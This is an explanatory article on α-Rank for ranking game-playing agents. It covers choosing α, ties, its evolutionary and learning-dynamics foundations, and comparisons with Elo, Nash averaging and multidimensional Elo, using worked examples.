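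PageRank, Google's original method for ordering web pages, is closely related to α-Rank. It follows an imaginary reader who clicks a random link on each page and occasionally jumps to a random page. It can rank agents if each agent links to the agents that beat it. Without the random jumps, the scores are 0.308 each for A and D, 0.231 for B and 0.154 for C. A and D tie because PageRank counts visits, and the walk always goes from A to D. α-Rank instead measures how long the population stays at each agent. It stays at A for three mutations on average, because only one of the other three agents can displace A, and at D for half as long, because two agents can displace D.

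Omidshafiei and colleagues acknowledge the connection but stress that PageRank's chain does not come from a model of evolution or from game theory. Rowland and colleagues nevertheless adapt methods from research on search engine optimisation, where the problem is to raise a page's PageRank by changing some links. They use these methods to calculate the highest and lowest score an agent could have when its payoffs are only known within a range.

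### Choosing α in practice

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend a sweep that starts with a small α, increases it exponentially and stops once the rankings converge. OpenSpiel has a function that does this and plots the scores against α, and its documentation recommends the function when the payoff bounds may be unknown.

Checking that the scores have settled is safer than checking only the order. In the four-agent game where A wins 51% against B, the order is B, A, D, C from α = 10 to α = 60, and someone watching only the order might stop there. A overtakes B only at about α = 69, when its narrow advantage makes a takeover likely enough. The smallest payoff gap determines how far the sweep has to go. For a mutant with a 51% win rate to take over 99% of the time, α has to be about 230. At α = 100, the value in OpenSpiel's examples, the same mutant takes over with probability 0.865. An α of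 100 is therefore ample for a table whose closest match-up is 55%, but not for one with near-even match-ups.

A sweep can also raise α too far. In theory, a unique set of scores exists for every finite α, but rounding can make it impossible to compute. In Battle of the Sexes with 50 members per population, the chance of leaving a matched profile at α = 0.4 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per mutation. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the probability of staying rounds to exactly 1. By α = 8, the chance of leaving is below 10⁻³⁴⁰, which is too small to store, so the computer replaces it with zero. The computed process then never leaves a matched profile, so any division of time between the two satisfies the equations, and the correct answer of 0.5 each can't be recovered from the matrix.

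Pieroth and Bichler search for this breaking point with an algorithm that starts at α = 10⁻⁵, doubles α until the computer can no longer find a unique set of scores, and uses the largest value that works. This is easy to automate, but the scores need not have converged at the point where the arithmetic fails. In one of their games, with payoffs of up to about 100, α was 6.71 in all twenty test cases. They lowered it in steps of 0.1 whenever the chain broke in a later case, and the smallest value they needed was 5.81.

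### Infinite α with a small perturbation

The alternative is to set α to infinity and add a little noise, so that the chain stays connected. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, give the rule for a single population. For n agents, the probability of moving from agent i to agent j is

- (1 − ε)/(n − 1) if j beats i,
- ε/(n − 1) if i beats j,
- 0.5/(n − 1) if they tie,

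where ε is a small number. OpenSpiel's code offers this version as an option. With ε = 0.01, the four agents score A 0.397, B 0.300, D 0.200 and C 0.103, very close to the exact limit.

The noise matters more when populations can get stuck in more than one profile. In the two-population stag hunt, a player loses 3 by leaving the stag profile and 1 by leaving the hare profile. At finite α, the stag profile's share is e^(98α) times the hare profile's, or about 18,000 times at α = 0.1, and this ratio grows with α. Under the perturbed rule, the size of the loss has no effect because every losing switch has probability proportional to ε, so each profile gets a share of about 0.5.

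A large finite α and a perturbed infinite α can give completely different scores, although evaluators tend to treat them as two ways of computing the same thing. Payoff margins stop affecting the finite-α ranking only within a group of agents or profiles that displace one another through winning switches. The ranking between separate groups depends almost entirely on the size of the losses needed to escape each group.

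### Ties

A tied mutant's chance of taking over a population of size m is 1/m for any α, so in the limit of large α a tie counts as 1/m of a win. Under Rashid and colleagues' rule, a tie counts as about half a win, whatever the population size.

The handling of ties can change scores considerably. Suppose A and B each win half of their games against each other, and the other results stay the same. In the limit, B scores 0.957 with 50 members, because the population returns to B through C or D much more often than a tied A mutant takes over. With ten members, B scores 0.829. Under the perturbed rule with a tiny ε, it scores 0.588. B comes first in all three cases, but comparing scores between studies requires knowing how each one handled ties.

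Exact ties are unlikely when each win rate comes from many games, but they are common in small samples and in games where many line-ups give the same payoff.

### Averaging over uncertain payoffs

All of this assumes that each payoff has one true value. Pieroth and Bichler started from school choice, where this doesn't hold because families submit only a ranked list of schools, without saying how much they prefer one to another. Whether a family does best by listing its favourite first can depend on how strong those preferences are. They propose the α-Rank-collection, which puts a probability distribution on the payoffs, runs α-Rank on each possible payoff table, and averages the scores.

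In Hawk-Dove, two players compete for a prize, and each can fight (hawk) or back down (dove). For a player who minds losing a fight only a little, hawk is always better. A player who minds it a lot does best by playing the opposite of the opponent's move. Suppose each player is independently of the first kind with probability p. If both players are of the first kind, α-Rank puts all the weight on both playing hawk. If only one is, that player fights and the other backs down. If neither is, the two profiles with one hawk and one dove get half the weight each. The average scores are p² for both playing hawk and (1 − p²)/2 for each profile with one hawk. Even at p = 0.98, the populations spend about 4% of their time in profiles where someone backs down.

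The larger example has five students and three schools, Gold, Silver and Bronze. Gold has two seats and the others have one each, and all three schools prefer the same three students to the other two. The Boston mechanism assigns the seats and makes each round's assignments final, so a student rejected by their first choice may find their second choice already full. A preferred student who lists Gold first and Bronze second has a two-thirds chance of Gold and a one-third chance of Bronze. If Gold is worth 100 and Bronze 25, the expected value is 75, so a preferred student who values Silver at more than 75 should list Silver first.

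The α-Rank scores follow this threshold. When Silver is worth 70 to every student, the four equilibrium profiles hold about 97% of the weight. Their weight falls sharply when Silver is worth around 75, and above that they have none. Pieroth and Bichler then drew the values at random, with means of 100, 70 and 25 and standard deviations of 6, 3 and 2, and averaged the scores over 1,000 draws. The four profiles kept only about 60% of the weight, so a single run at the average values would have made the outcome look far too certain. They leave the question of how well such scores predict people's behavior to later work.

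The same averaging would soften the jump at 50% in a ranking of agents. If A's win rate against B is equally likely to be 51% or 49%, the average of the two limiting rankings gives B 0.65, A 0.20, D 0.10 and C 0.05. But Pieroth and Bichler designed the method for payoffs that actually vary, and a win rate near 50% is often uncertain only because the agents have played too few games.

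## Why should time spent by an evolving population count as strength?

The populations in α-Rank are imaginary, since Go programs don't copy their neighbours, so the case for treating the share of time a population spends on an agent as that agent's strength has to come from theory. Some of that theory concerns mutation, and economists used it to choose between equilibria long before anyone used it to rank AI agents. The rest concerns learning. Omidshafiei and colleagues argue that α-Rank's populations spend their time roughly where learning players would end up, which later work has confirmed for some games and refuted for others.

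### Rare mutations

The reduction from mixed populations to uniform ones depends on a theorem that Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*. Their proof covers copying processes in which an unused strategy stays absent and no population stays mixed forever. McAvoy (2015) gave a second proof in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* and extended the result to a wider class of copying processes.

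α-Rank needs the theorem for several populations at once, which is the version that Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, proved. They require that any strategy in use has some chance of gaining users, however badly it is doing. The logistic copying rule meets this condition at every finite α, but not at infinite α, where nobody copies a worse agent. The theorem also leaves out players who work out a best reply for themselves, since they can bring back a strategy that nobody is using.

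The longer a takeover lasts, the rarer mutations must be. In a population of 50 at α = 10, a successful mutant needs about 850 meetings on average to take over if its win rate is 55%, and about 4,800 if its win rate is 50%. Mutations therefore have to be much rarer than one in several thousand meetings. The rare-mutation limit is still a common simplification, and *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) uses it for most of its results. However, the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson have argued that people experiment too often for it to suit economic life. It may not suit AI either, since developers release new versions all the time.

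### Time shares as a way to choose between equilibria

Many games have several equilibria, and game theorists have long wanted a reason to expect one over another. In Peyton Young's 1993 model of how conventions form, players look at a sample of what others did recently, choose the best reply, and occasionally make a mistake. They can only move from one convention to another through a run of mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, the long-run shares of time concentrate on the conventions that take the most mistakes to leave. Economists call a convention stochastically stable if its share of time stays above zero in this limit.

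In the stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is always worth 1, suppose players in Young's model look at ten past choices. If everyone has been hunting hares, three mistaken stag hunts in the sample make the stag the better choice, but if everyone has been hunting stags, it takes eight mistaken hare hunts to make the hare better. Eight mistakes close together are far less likely than three, so the stag's share approaches 1. The two-population version of α-Rank also favours the stag, whereas the one-population version ranks the hare first.

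Veller and Hayward apply the same idea to games where one player sends a message to another. Such a game can have several equilibria, with messages ranging from nearly empty to informative, and the populations in their model favour the most informative equilibrium. In a second signalling game, the populations favour the equilibrium that a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium selects. But the populations spend a significant share of time outside equilibrium, especially when they are small.

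This work uses time shares to identify the most likely outcome. α-Rank also uses them as a scale for comparing strategies that keep replacing one another, which is a much stronger use. Showing that populations nearly always hunt stags doesn't establish that an agent with a time share of 0.4 is twice as good as one with 0.2.

### Learning players often go round in circles

If learning players always reached a Nash equilibrium, an evaluator could score each agent by its weight in the equilibrium. Replicator dynamics are the standard model for studying whether they do. They describe a very large population in which an agent's share xᵢ grows when the agent does better than average:

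rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (agent i's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

The replicator equations came from biology, but they also approximate a common learning method called multiplicative weights. A player using this method gives each option a weight, raises the weights of options that did well, and plays each option in proportion to its weight. The approximation improves as the adjustments get smaller.

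In Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average payoff of rock is the share of scissors minus the share of paper. Paper's is the share of rock minus the share of scissors, and scissors' is the share of paper minus the share of rock. These payoffs are also the growth rates of the three shares, and they add up to zero, so the product of the shares never changes. A population that starts with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors has a product of 0.03, while the equilibrium, where each share is a third, has a product of 0.037. The population therefore circles the equilibrium without reaching it, and each share swings between about 18% and 52%.

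Each share still averages a third over time. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, note that such averages approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Omidshafiei and colleagues accept this but object that averages show little about what players are doing at any given time.

Outside zero-sum games, players who keep cycling can do better than they would in equilibrium. In a game due to James Jordan, three players sit in a circle, and each chooses heads or tails and wants to differ from the player on their left. In equilibrium all three flip coins, and each succeeds half the time. Under replicator dynamics, play approaches a cycle through the six profiles in which the players don't all choose the same side, and two of the three players succeed in each.

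Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, cite proofs that no dynamic reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Equilibria are also hard to compute. Omidshafiei and colleagues conclude that evaluators should look at where the dynamics go instead of asking where players ought to settle.

### The response graph and its sinks

Replicator dynamics are hard to follow when there are more than a few agents, and they can be chaotic. α-Rank replaces them with a response graph whose nodes are strategy profiles. An arrow leads from one profile to another if a single player can make the change by switching strategies and does at least as well.

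To see how it works, take Matching Pennies, in which player 1 wants the two coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ, and add the option to pass. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails | Player 2: Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1: Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1: Pass | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |

At (Heads, Heads), player 2 gains by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains by switching to tails too, player 2 goes back to heads, and player 1 follows. The arrows go round in a loop:

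(Heads, Heads) → (Heads, Tails) → (Tails, Tails) → (Tails, Heads) → (Heads, Heads).

No player on this loop gains by passing, so no arrow leaves it. At (Pass, Pass), a player who switches loses 2, so no arrow leaves that profile either. In each of the other four profiles, exactly one player passes, and arrows lead to both the loop and (Pass, Pass).

The loop and (Pass, Pass) are the sink components of this game. A sink component is a set of profiles that can all reach one another along arrows and that no arrow leaves. When it contains a single profile, that profile is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced such sets in 2005 under the name sink equilibria, using a graph that only allows best replies. They used them to measure how much worse a group does when its members play selfishly.

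A Markov–Conley chain is a random walk on one sink component. In Omidshafiei and colleagues' version, every switch that raises a player's payoff has the same probability, and switches between equal payoffs have a lower probability. They prove that α-Rank's process becomes this walk as α goes to infinity. On the loop, exactly one switch is profitable at each profile, so the walk spends a quarter of its time at each of the four profiles.

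If the walk starts in the loop or at (Pass, Pass), it stays there, so it doesn't determine how to divide time between the two. As in the stag hunt, the division depends on the kind of noise. A large finite α gives almost all the time to (Pass, Pass), which is harder to leave, while the perturbed infinite-α rule gives each of the five profiles 0.2 of the time, for a total of 0.8 in the loop.

### Chain recurrence and Conley's theorem

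The link between this graph and replicator dynamics comes from topology. In 1978 Charles Conley published a theorem that describes the long-run behaviour of any continuous system of this kind, using a looser definition of returning to a starting point.

Omidshafiei and colleagues explain chain recurrence with two characters. Alice simulates a system on a computer that makes a small rounding error at each step, and Bob controls the errors. If Bob can always steer her back to her starting point, however small the errors and however long she simulates between them, the point is chain recurrent. Two points belong to the same chain component if Bob can steer her from either one to the other.

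In Rock-Paper-Scissors, every mixture of the three is chain recurrent, since the population returns to it without any help. Bob can also push Alice slightly outwards or inwards on each lap, and so move her between any two loops. All the mixtures therefore form one chain component. The coordination game, where two players each get a reward for making the same choice, has five separate components. Four are the profiles in which both populations are uniform, and the fifth is the mixture at which both players are indifferent. (Omidshafiei and colleagues at one point say the game has five Markov–Conley chains, but it has two, one for each matched profile.)

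By Conley's theorem, every point either belongs to a chain component or moves towards one. There is always a quantity, like height on a landscape, that falls along every path outside the components and is constant within each of them. Play in a game therefore always is in a chain component or moves towards one, but it need not approach an equilibrium.

Most of these destinations are easy to leave. In the coordination game, a tiny push away from the indifferent mixture sends the populations to one of the matched profiles. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore focus on attractors, which are components that Bob's errors cannot take Alice out of and that all nearby points move toward.

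### What the 2019 paper proves about attractors

The α-Rank paper proves that there are finitely many of these attracting components under replicator dynamics. It also proves that each contains at least one Markov–Conley chain, and that each Markov–Conley chain lies in exactly one chain component.

The proof uses the fact that replicator dynamics, after a change of variables, move mixtures like an incompressible fluid. A region of fully mixed populations can't draw in everything around it, because the fluid would have to shrink. An attractor must therefore touch the edge, where some agents are absent. Repeating the argument on the edge shows that the attractor must contain at least one profile with uniform populations. If a few copies of a better agent enter one of those populations, that agent takes over. The attractor must therefore contain every profile that the arrows lead to, including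 a whole sink component.

The theorem doesn't establish that every game has an attracting component, that each attracting component contains only one sink component, or that every sink component belongs to an attracting component. It also doesn't establish anything about time. The equal probabilities in a Markov–Conley chain are part of its definition and are not derived from replicator dynamics. Omidshafiei and colleagues say that other choices may deserve study.

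The paper's other link to replicator dynamics covers only two agents at a time. In a very large population, the share x of the population using a mutant's agent grows at the rate x(1 − x) × tanh(αΔ/2), where Δ is the agent's payoff advantage and tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. This resembles the replicator equation but uses payoffs from head-to-head meetings. In the stag hunt with one population, stag hunting spreads under replicator dynamics once more than a quarter of the population hunts stags, but it always declines under head-to-head copying.

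### What later work established

In their 2022 paper, Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames point out that α-Rank is valid only if the sink components of the response graph are good stand-ins for the components that replicator dynamics lead to. They proved that components with no way out always exist under replicator dynamics, and that each of them contains a sink component. Each also contains every mixture made up only of that sink component's profiles, which they call the sink component's content. They conjectured that the two kinds of component match one to one.

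For zero-sum games the match is exact. Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every such game has one attractor, which is the content of the game's only sink component and draws in every population where all strategies are present. The result covers games with one or two populations. It applies to any table of two-player win rates, since subtracting 50% from every entry makes the game zero-sum.

The attractor depends only on which of two strategies a player prefers, not on how strong the preference is. In one example, raising a single payoff from 3 to 4 changes which strategies the Nash equilibrium uses but leaves the attractor the same. This gives some support to the infinite-α limit, which also ignores the strength of preferences.

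But an attractor can be much larger than the set of agents that survive. The four-agent game from earlier has a single sink component containing all four agents, so its attractor is the whole range of mixtures. Yet under replicator dynamics, C dies out from any starting mixture that includes all four. The equilibrium mixture is 80% A, 10% B and 10% D, and C wins only 46% of its games against it. C belongs to the attractor only because a few C users in a population almost entirely of D multiply before they decline. α-Rank still gives C a score of 0.1 in the infinite-α limit.

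α-Rank can give a positive score to a strategy when another strategy is always better. Suppose player 2 in ordinary Matching Pennies has a second version of tails that always pays 0.1 less, with player 1 collecting the difference. Replicator dynamics eliminate this version, but it scores 0.107 in the infinite-α limit of α-Rank because player 2 is equally likely to switch from heads to either version of tails.

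Outside zero-sum games, the conjecture is false. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, found games with two sink components and only one attractor. Christos Papadimitriou is also one of the inventors of α-Rank. Their three-player example contains a small game with two options, 0 and 1, in which everyone gets 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and nothing otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), any single player's switch gives everyone 1, and no further switch in this small game is profitable. So the arrows never lead to (1, 1, 1). But if all three populations shift towards option 1 together, with a share w using it, then

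rate of change of w = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)².

This is positive except at 0, ½ and 1. The populations drift up to ½, a tiny push takes them past it, and they continue to (1, 1, 1). In the full game, which gives two of the players a third option, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) belong to different sink components. Replicator dynamics with small errors can therefore move from the first to the second without anyone making a losing switch. α-Rank cannot reproduce this route because it assumes mutations are rare, so only one population can change at a time.

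For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou needed a more elaborate game, made by linking several copies of a smaller one. They also give a condition, called pseudoconvexity, under which a sink component's content is an attractor in a two-player game. In every two-by-two piece of the game with three profiles in the component and one outside it, the gains from moving in at the corner opposite the outside profile must at least match the losses. A computer can check this quickly. All two-player zero-sum games satisfy the condition, and so do some others.

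The theoretical foundation is therefore strongest for two-player games with a winner and a loser, where Elo ratings and equilibrium-based scores are also available. In games with more players or mixed interests, where α-Rank was supposed to help most, a separate group in its ranking may not be a separate long-run outcome of learning. Each attractor still contains at least one sink component.

### Other ways of copying, and other scores

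The theorems concern which agents or profiles belong together in the long run, but they do not determine the shares of time within a group, which decide the ranking order. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose the logistic rule partly for convenience. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012) lists three other rules as the most commonly used. Under unconditional imitation, a member copies anyone who did better. Under proportional update, the chance of copying grows with the payoff difference. Under the Moran process, members reproduce at rates that depend on their payoffs, and each copy replaces a random member.

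The four-agent game shows how much the choice matters. The table uses the same win rates throughout, with 50 members wherever population size matters:

| How agents replace one another | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic copying, α = 10 | 0.432 | 0.348 | 0.084 | 0.137 |
| Unconditional imitation or proportional update | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Moran process, with head-to-head win rate as reproduction rate | 0.476 | 0.435 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
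| Challenger replaces incumbent with probability equal to its win rate | 0.270 | 0.472 | 0.164 | 0.094 |
| Replicator dynamics, averaged over time | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |

Unconditional imitation and proportional update give the same scores as α-Rank with infinite α, because individuals never copy a worse agent, so a better mutant always takes over eventually.

A comes first in every row except the fourth, where B does. A's lead over B in the other rows ranges from four to seventy percentage points. C scores higher than D in one row and lower in the others. The long-run group is nearly the same under all five processes, with C the only exception, but the agents' scores differ from one process to the next.

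Biggar and Shames (2025) make the same point more generally in *Preference graphs*. Any process that follows all the arrows of the response graph and no others ends up in the same sink components. But the share of time it spends at each profile depends on the probabilities on the arrows, and there may be no canonical way to choose them. Biggar and Shames say that one candidate, making each probability proportional to the payoff gain, needs more study.

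Learning rules that don't rely on copying can lead to different profiles. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Dean Foster and Peyton Young built a game with nine strategies per player in which fictitious play, from some starting points, settles into a cycle of 18 profiles. The cycle is not a sink component, so α-Rank would give those profiles almost no weight.

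### Description, not advice

Omidshafiei and colleagues answer the objection that agents don't evolve by calling their method "descriptive rather than prescriptive". α-Rank identifies the strategies that last when players keep switching to better ones, and a high score indicates that a strategy resists replacement by a mutant. They say it makes no recommendation, whereas a Nash equilibrium prescribes what a rational player should do.

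This is a fair answer to anyone who criticises the scores as bad advice. In the biased version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, nobody should play all three options equally often, and the three-way tie isn't a recommendation to do so. But if the scores are a description, they have to describe something, and fixed programs on a leaderboard don't switch strategies, though the people who use them do switch programs. A trading firm that sees a rival's program doing better may well adopt it, and then the model's copying roughly describes a market. However, firms don't wait for one program to take over the market before trying another, and they usually judge a program by its results against the whole field, not against one competitor.

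Even without a real population, the score can summarise which agents beat which. It depends both on how well an agent resists replacement and on how often the population arrives at that agent. In the infinite-α limit of the four-agent game, C and D are equally resistant because each loses to two other agents, but D scores twice as much because the population arrives at it twice as often.

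## How do its verdicts differ from those of Elo and Nash averaging?

In the four-agent game, average win rate and Elo rank the agents B, A, C, D, while α-Rank with a large α ranks them A, B, D, C. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, ties A, B and D for first and puts C last. The methods use the same six win rates but disagree because they weight the opponents differently.

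### Scoring against an equilibrium

Nash averaging starts from an imaginary contest in which two people each pick an agent from the pool and want it to win. If one agent beats all the others, both pick it. Otherwise any predictable pick can lose to another agent, so they pick at random with carefully chosen probabilities. The Nash equilibrium of this contest is a mixture of agents that no agent beats on average. An agent's score, or Nash average, is its average result against that mixture.

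For the four agents, let the payoff be the win rate minus 50%, so that winning 55% of games counts as +0.05. Suppose the mixture contains A, B and D with probabilities a, b and d, and leaves out C. The average results against it are

A: 0.05b − 0.05d

B: −0.05a + 0.40d

C: −0.05a − 0.40b + 0.40d

D: 0.05a − 0.40b

If A, B or D scored better than the other two, both people would pick it more often, so all three must score the same. That score must be zero, because the mixture breaks even against itself. This gives b = d and a = 8d, so the mixture is 80% A, 10% B and 10% D. C scores −0.04 against this mixture, so leaving it out was correct.

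Balduzzi and colleagues measure results in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a win rate p, because Elo ratings add up on that scale. This changes the mixture to 84.6% A and 7.7% each for B and D, and C's score to −0.17. The ranking stays the same. The table uses win rates:

| Agent | Average win rate | Elo rating | α-Rank, large α | Weight in the equilibrium | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.517 | +9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
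| B | 0.750 | +149 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.483 | −9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.250 | −149 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Any agent with a positive weight in the equilibrium gets a score of zero, so ties for first place are normal when the best agents form a cycle. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, consider this a strength because they think a rating shouldn't separate agents that beat one another in a loop. One of their examples is the 2018/19 season of English football's Premier League. Liverpool had the better record against every club except Manchester City, which had an even record against several mid-table clubs. Chelsea, Crystal Palace and Leicester beat one another in a loop. The equilibrium gives most of its weight to Manchester City and the clubs in a weak cycle with it, and Leicester and Crystal Palace get the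 same top score as Manchester City. This is useful to someone who wants to know which clubs could trouble the favourites, but not to someone who has to choose one club.

### Why the orders differ

B leads on average win rate because of its heavy wins over C and D. When α is large, the size of those wins does not affect α-Rank, which puts A first because only D can displace A.

Nash averaging takes the size of wins into account, but it gives C no weight as an opponent, so B gains nothing by beating C heavily. B's win rate against C could fall from 90% to 51% and the equilibrium would stay the same. B's wins against D exactly offset its narrow losses to A, which makes up most of the mixture.

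Strangely, both α-Rank and Nash averaging rank D above C, although C wins 90% of their games. B and C each win 45% of their games against A and 90% against D, but B does much better than C against both B and C. B is therefore never a worse choice than C. No agent can replace D in the same way, because only D beats A. C's advantage over D matters only when facing D, and B does just as well there.

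α-Rank puts D above C for a different reason, which is that the populations go through D every time they leave A. All the methods agree that B is better than C.

### A mixture to play and a share of time

The equilibrium gives each agent both a weight and a score. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating based on weights a mass rating and puts α-Rank in this category, since its shares of time also add up to one. However, α-Rank's 0.4 for A and the equilibrium's 0.8 have different properties, so they are not two estimates of the same quantity.

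No agent does better than break even against the equilibrium mixture, but some do against α-Rank's shares. Against an opponent who picks A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, B wins 60% of its games, A 51%, C 44% and D 36%. B is therefore the best choice against the populations that α-Rank describes, although α-Rank ranks it second.

The same thing happens in a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors that Marris and Lanctot's team analysed, where rock always beats scissors, paper beats rock 80% of the time and scissors beat paper 70% of the time. α-Rank gives each option a weight of one third. Against that mixture, rock wins 56.7% of the time, paper 53.3% and scissors 40%. Against the Nash equilibrium mixture, each wins half the time.

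Equilibrium weights are a poor measure of strength. In a cycle of three agents, each agent's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A's weight is eight times B's because B beats D by 40 points, while D beats A by 5. If B improved against D, A's weight would rise and B's would fall. This is a reason to rank agents by their scores against the mixture and to use the weights only to see which agents matter.

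Like α-Rank with infinite α, Nash averaging can change abruptly when a win rate crosses 50%. If A wins 51% of its games against B, then A, B and D tie at 0 and C scores −0.08. If A wins 49%, B beats everyone and gets all the weight in the mixture. A then scores −0.01, but C and D both drop to −0.40. D goes from joint first to joint last, although none of its results have changed. Balduzzi and colleagues give a similar example and concede that their continuity guarantee is weak, because it ensures only that a mixture that was unbeatable before a small change in the payoffs is nearly unbeatable afterwards.

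### Copies in the pool

A clone is an exact or near-exact copy of an agent in the pool. Marris and Liu's team define a rating as clone invariant if adding an exact copy gives the copy the same rating as the original and leaves all other ratings unchanged. Shares that add up to one can't pass this test, because the copy's share must be taken from the existing agents. A fairer test for α-Rank is the one Balduzzi and colleagues use for equilibrium weights, in which the copies split the original's share and all other shares stay the same.

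In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three agents have an Elo rating of 0. Adding a second copy of C raises B's rating to +63 and lowers A's to −63, because B now beats two opponents and A loses to two. α-Rank has the same flaw. In the limit of large α, its scores go from a third each to 0.4 for B and 0.2 for each of the others. Nash averaging splits the original C's weight between the two copies, and every agent still scores zero.

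The four-agent game shows that a copy can change the winner as well as break a tie. Suppose someone enters a second copy of D, and the two copies each win half of their games against each other. In the limit of large α, the balance equations become

2A = B + C, B = C + 2D, 2C = 2D, 2D = A,

where D is the share of each copy. The solution is in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1 : 1 : 1.

| Agent | Average win rate | with a copy of D | α-Rank, large α | with a copy of D | Equilibrium weight | with a copy of D |
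|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.750 | 0.788 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.483 | 0.588 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| D (each copy) | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

B overtakes A in α-Rank, although no agent has become better or worse. B also overtakes A at α = 10 with 50 members, scoring 0.444 to A's 0.275. In average win rate and Elo, B stays first, but C moves above A because it now has two opponents it beats 90% of the time. Only the equilibrium is unaffected. With five copies of D in the pool, α-Rank puts C above A, by 0.147 to 0.118.

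Adding a second copy of the winner, A, also distorts the ranking. Each copy scores 0.25 in α-Rank, and so does D, which was third before. B falls to 0.167. The populations now spend half their time on the two copies of A, and D gains members from both.

This happens because an α-Rank mutant is equally likely to use any other agent in the pool, so a second copy of D doubles the rate at which D mutants appear in a population of A users. Unlike an average, α-Rank doesn't weight all opponents equally when it scores an agent, but it still weights all agents equally when it generates mutants. If copies shared a single agent's chance of appearing, A, B and C would keep their original scores. An evaluator could do this for exact copies, which have identical results, but for near-copies would have to decide how similar two agents must be.

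Near-copies are just as disruptive as perfect copies. Suppose the new agent is a slightly weaker D, whose win rate is one percentage point lower than D's against A, B and C, and 49% against D. In α-Rank's large-α limit, A, B and C get exactly the same scores as they do with a perfect copy. In Nash averaging, the weaker D gets no weight and a score of −0.01, and nothing else changes.

Marris and Liu's team list Elo and plain averages as methods that clones can distort. They give no example with α-Rank, but they write that every earlier clone-invariant method relies on a Nash equilibrium and works only for two-player zero-sum games, which is not true of α-Rank.

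Nash averaging loses its protection when both players can gain or lose together. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows this with Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The game has three equilibria. In one, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and in the other two, one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

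Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. In the original game, that is the random equilibrium, whose entropy is 0.57, while the others have 0. If a copy of "straight" is added, a driver who always goes straight can choose between the two versions at random. This raises the entropy of the one-sided equilibria to 0.693, while the random equilibrium reaches only 0.689. The copy therefore changes which equilibrium the method selects, which changes the ratings. Later methods, including the one in *Deviation Ratings*, aim to prevent this in games with any number of players.

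### Weak opponents and missing ones

Nash averaging ignores additional copies of an agent, but adding or removing a single agent with a distinct strength can greatly change its ratings. If D leaves the four-agent pool, A beats both remaining agents, so the Nash mixture consists of A alone. B and C are then both rated −0.05, because each wins 45% of its games against A, even though B beats C 90% of the time.

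The effect is stronger when agents are evaluated on tasks instead of against each other. In this version, one player picks an agent and the other picks a task to make that agent's score as low as possible. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that human players tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans and that earlier comparisons had favoured games in which programs did well.

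In their 2023 voting paper, Lanctot and colleagues examined which games receive weight in the Nash averaging equilibrium. With eight agents and 54 Atari games, four agents tied for first place and only four games had any weight. Adding a human player and a random player produced a different four-way tie and a different set of four games, only one of which was in the first set. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, the method put 86.5% of the weight on online shopping, the only task on which GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, did not come first. GPT-4 therefore tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

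This isn't a flaw if an opponent chooses the task, because the opponent would choose the one that suits GPT-4 least. But most users choose their own tasks, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control of the weights away from the user.

### Adding cycles to Elo

Another way to deal with cycles is to keep Elo's forecasts and give each agent more than one number. Balduzzi and colleagues do this with multidimensional Elo, or mElo. The simplest version gives agent i a rating rᵢ and two further numbers, cᵢ and dᵢ, and predicts

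log-odds of i beating j = rᵢ − rⱼ + (cᵢdⱼ − dᵢcⱼ).

The term in brackets changes sign when i and j are swapped, so any advantage it gives one agent is a disadvantage for the other. One can think of the two extra numbers as coordinates on a plane. If rock, paper and scissors are equally spaced around a circle, the term gives each option an advantage against one neighbour and a disadvantage against the other.

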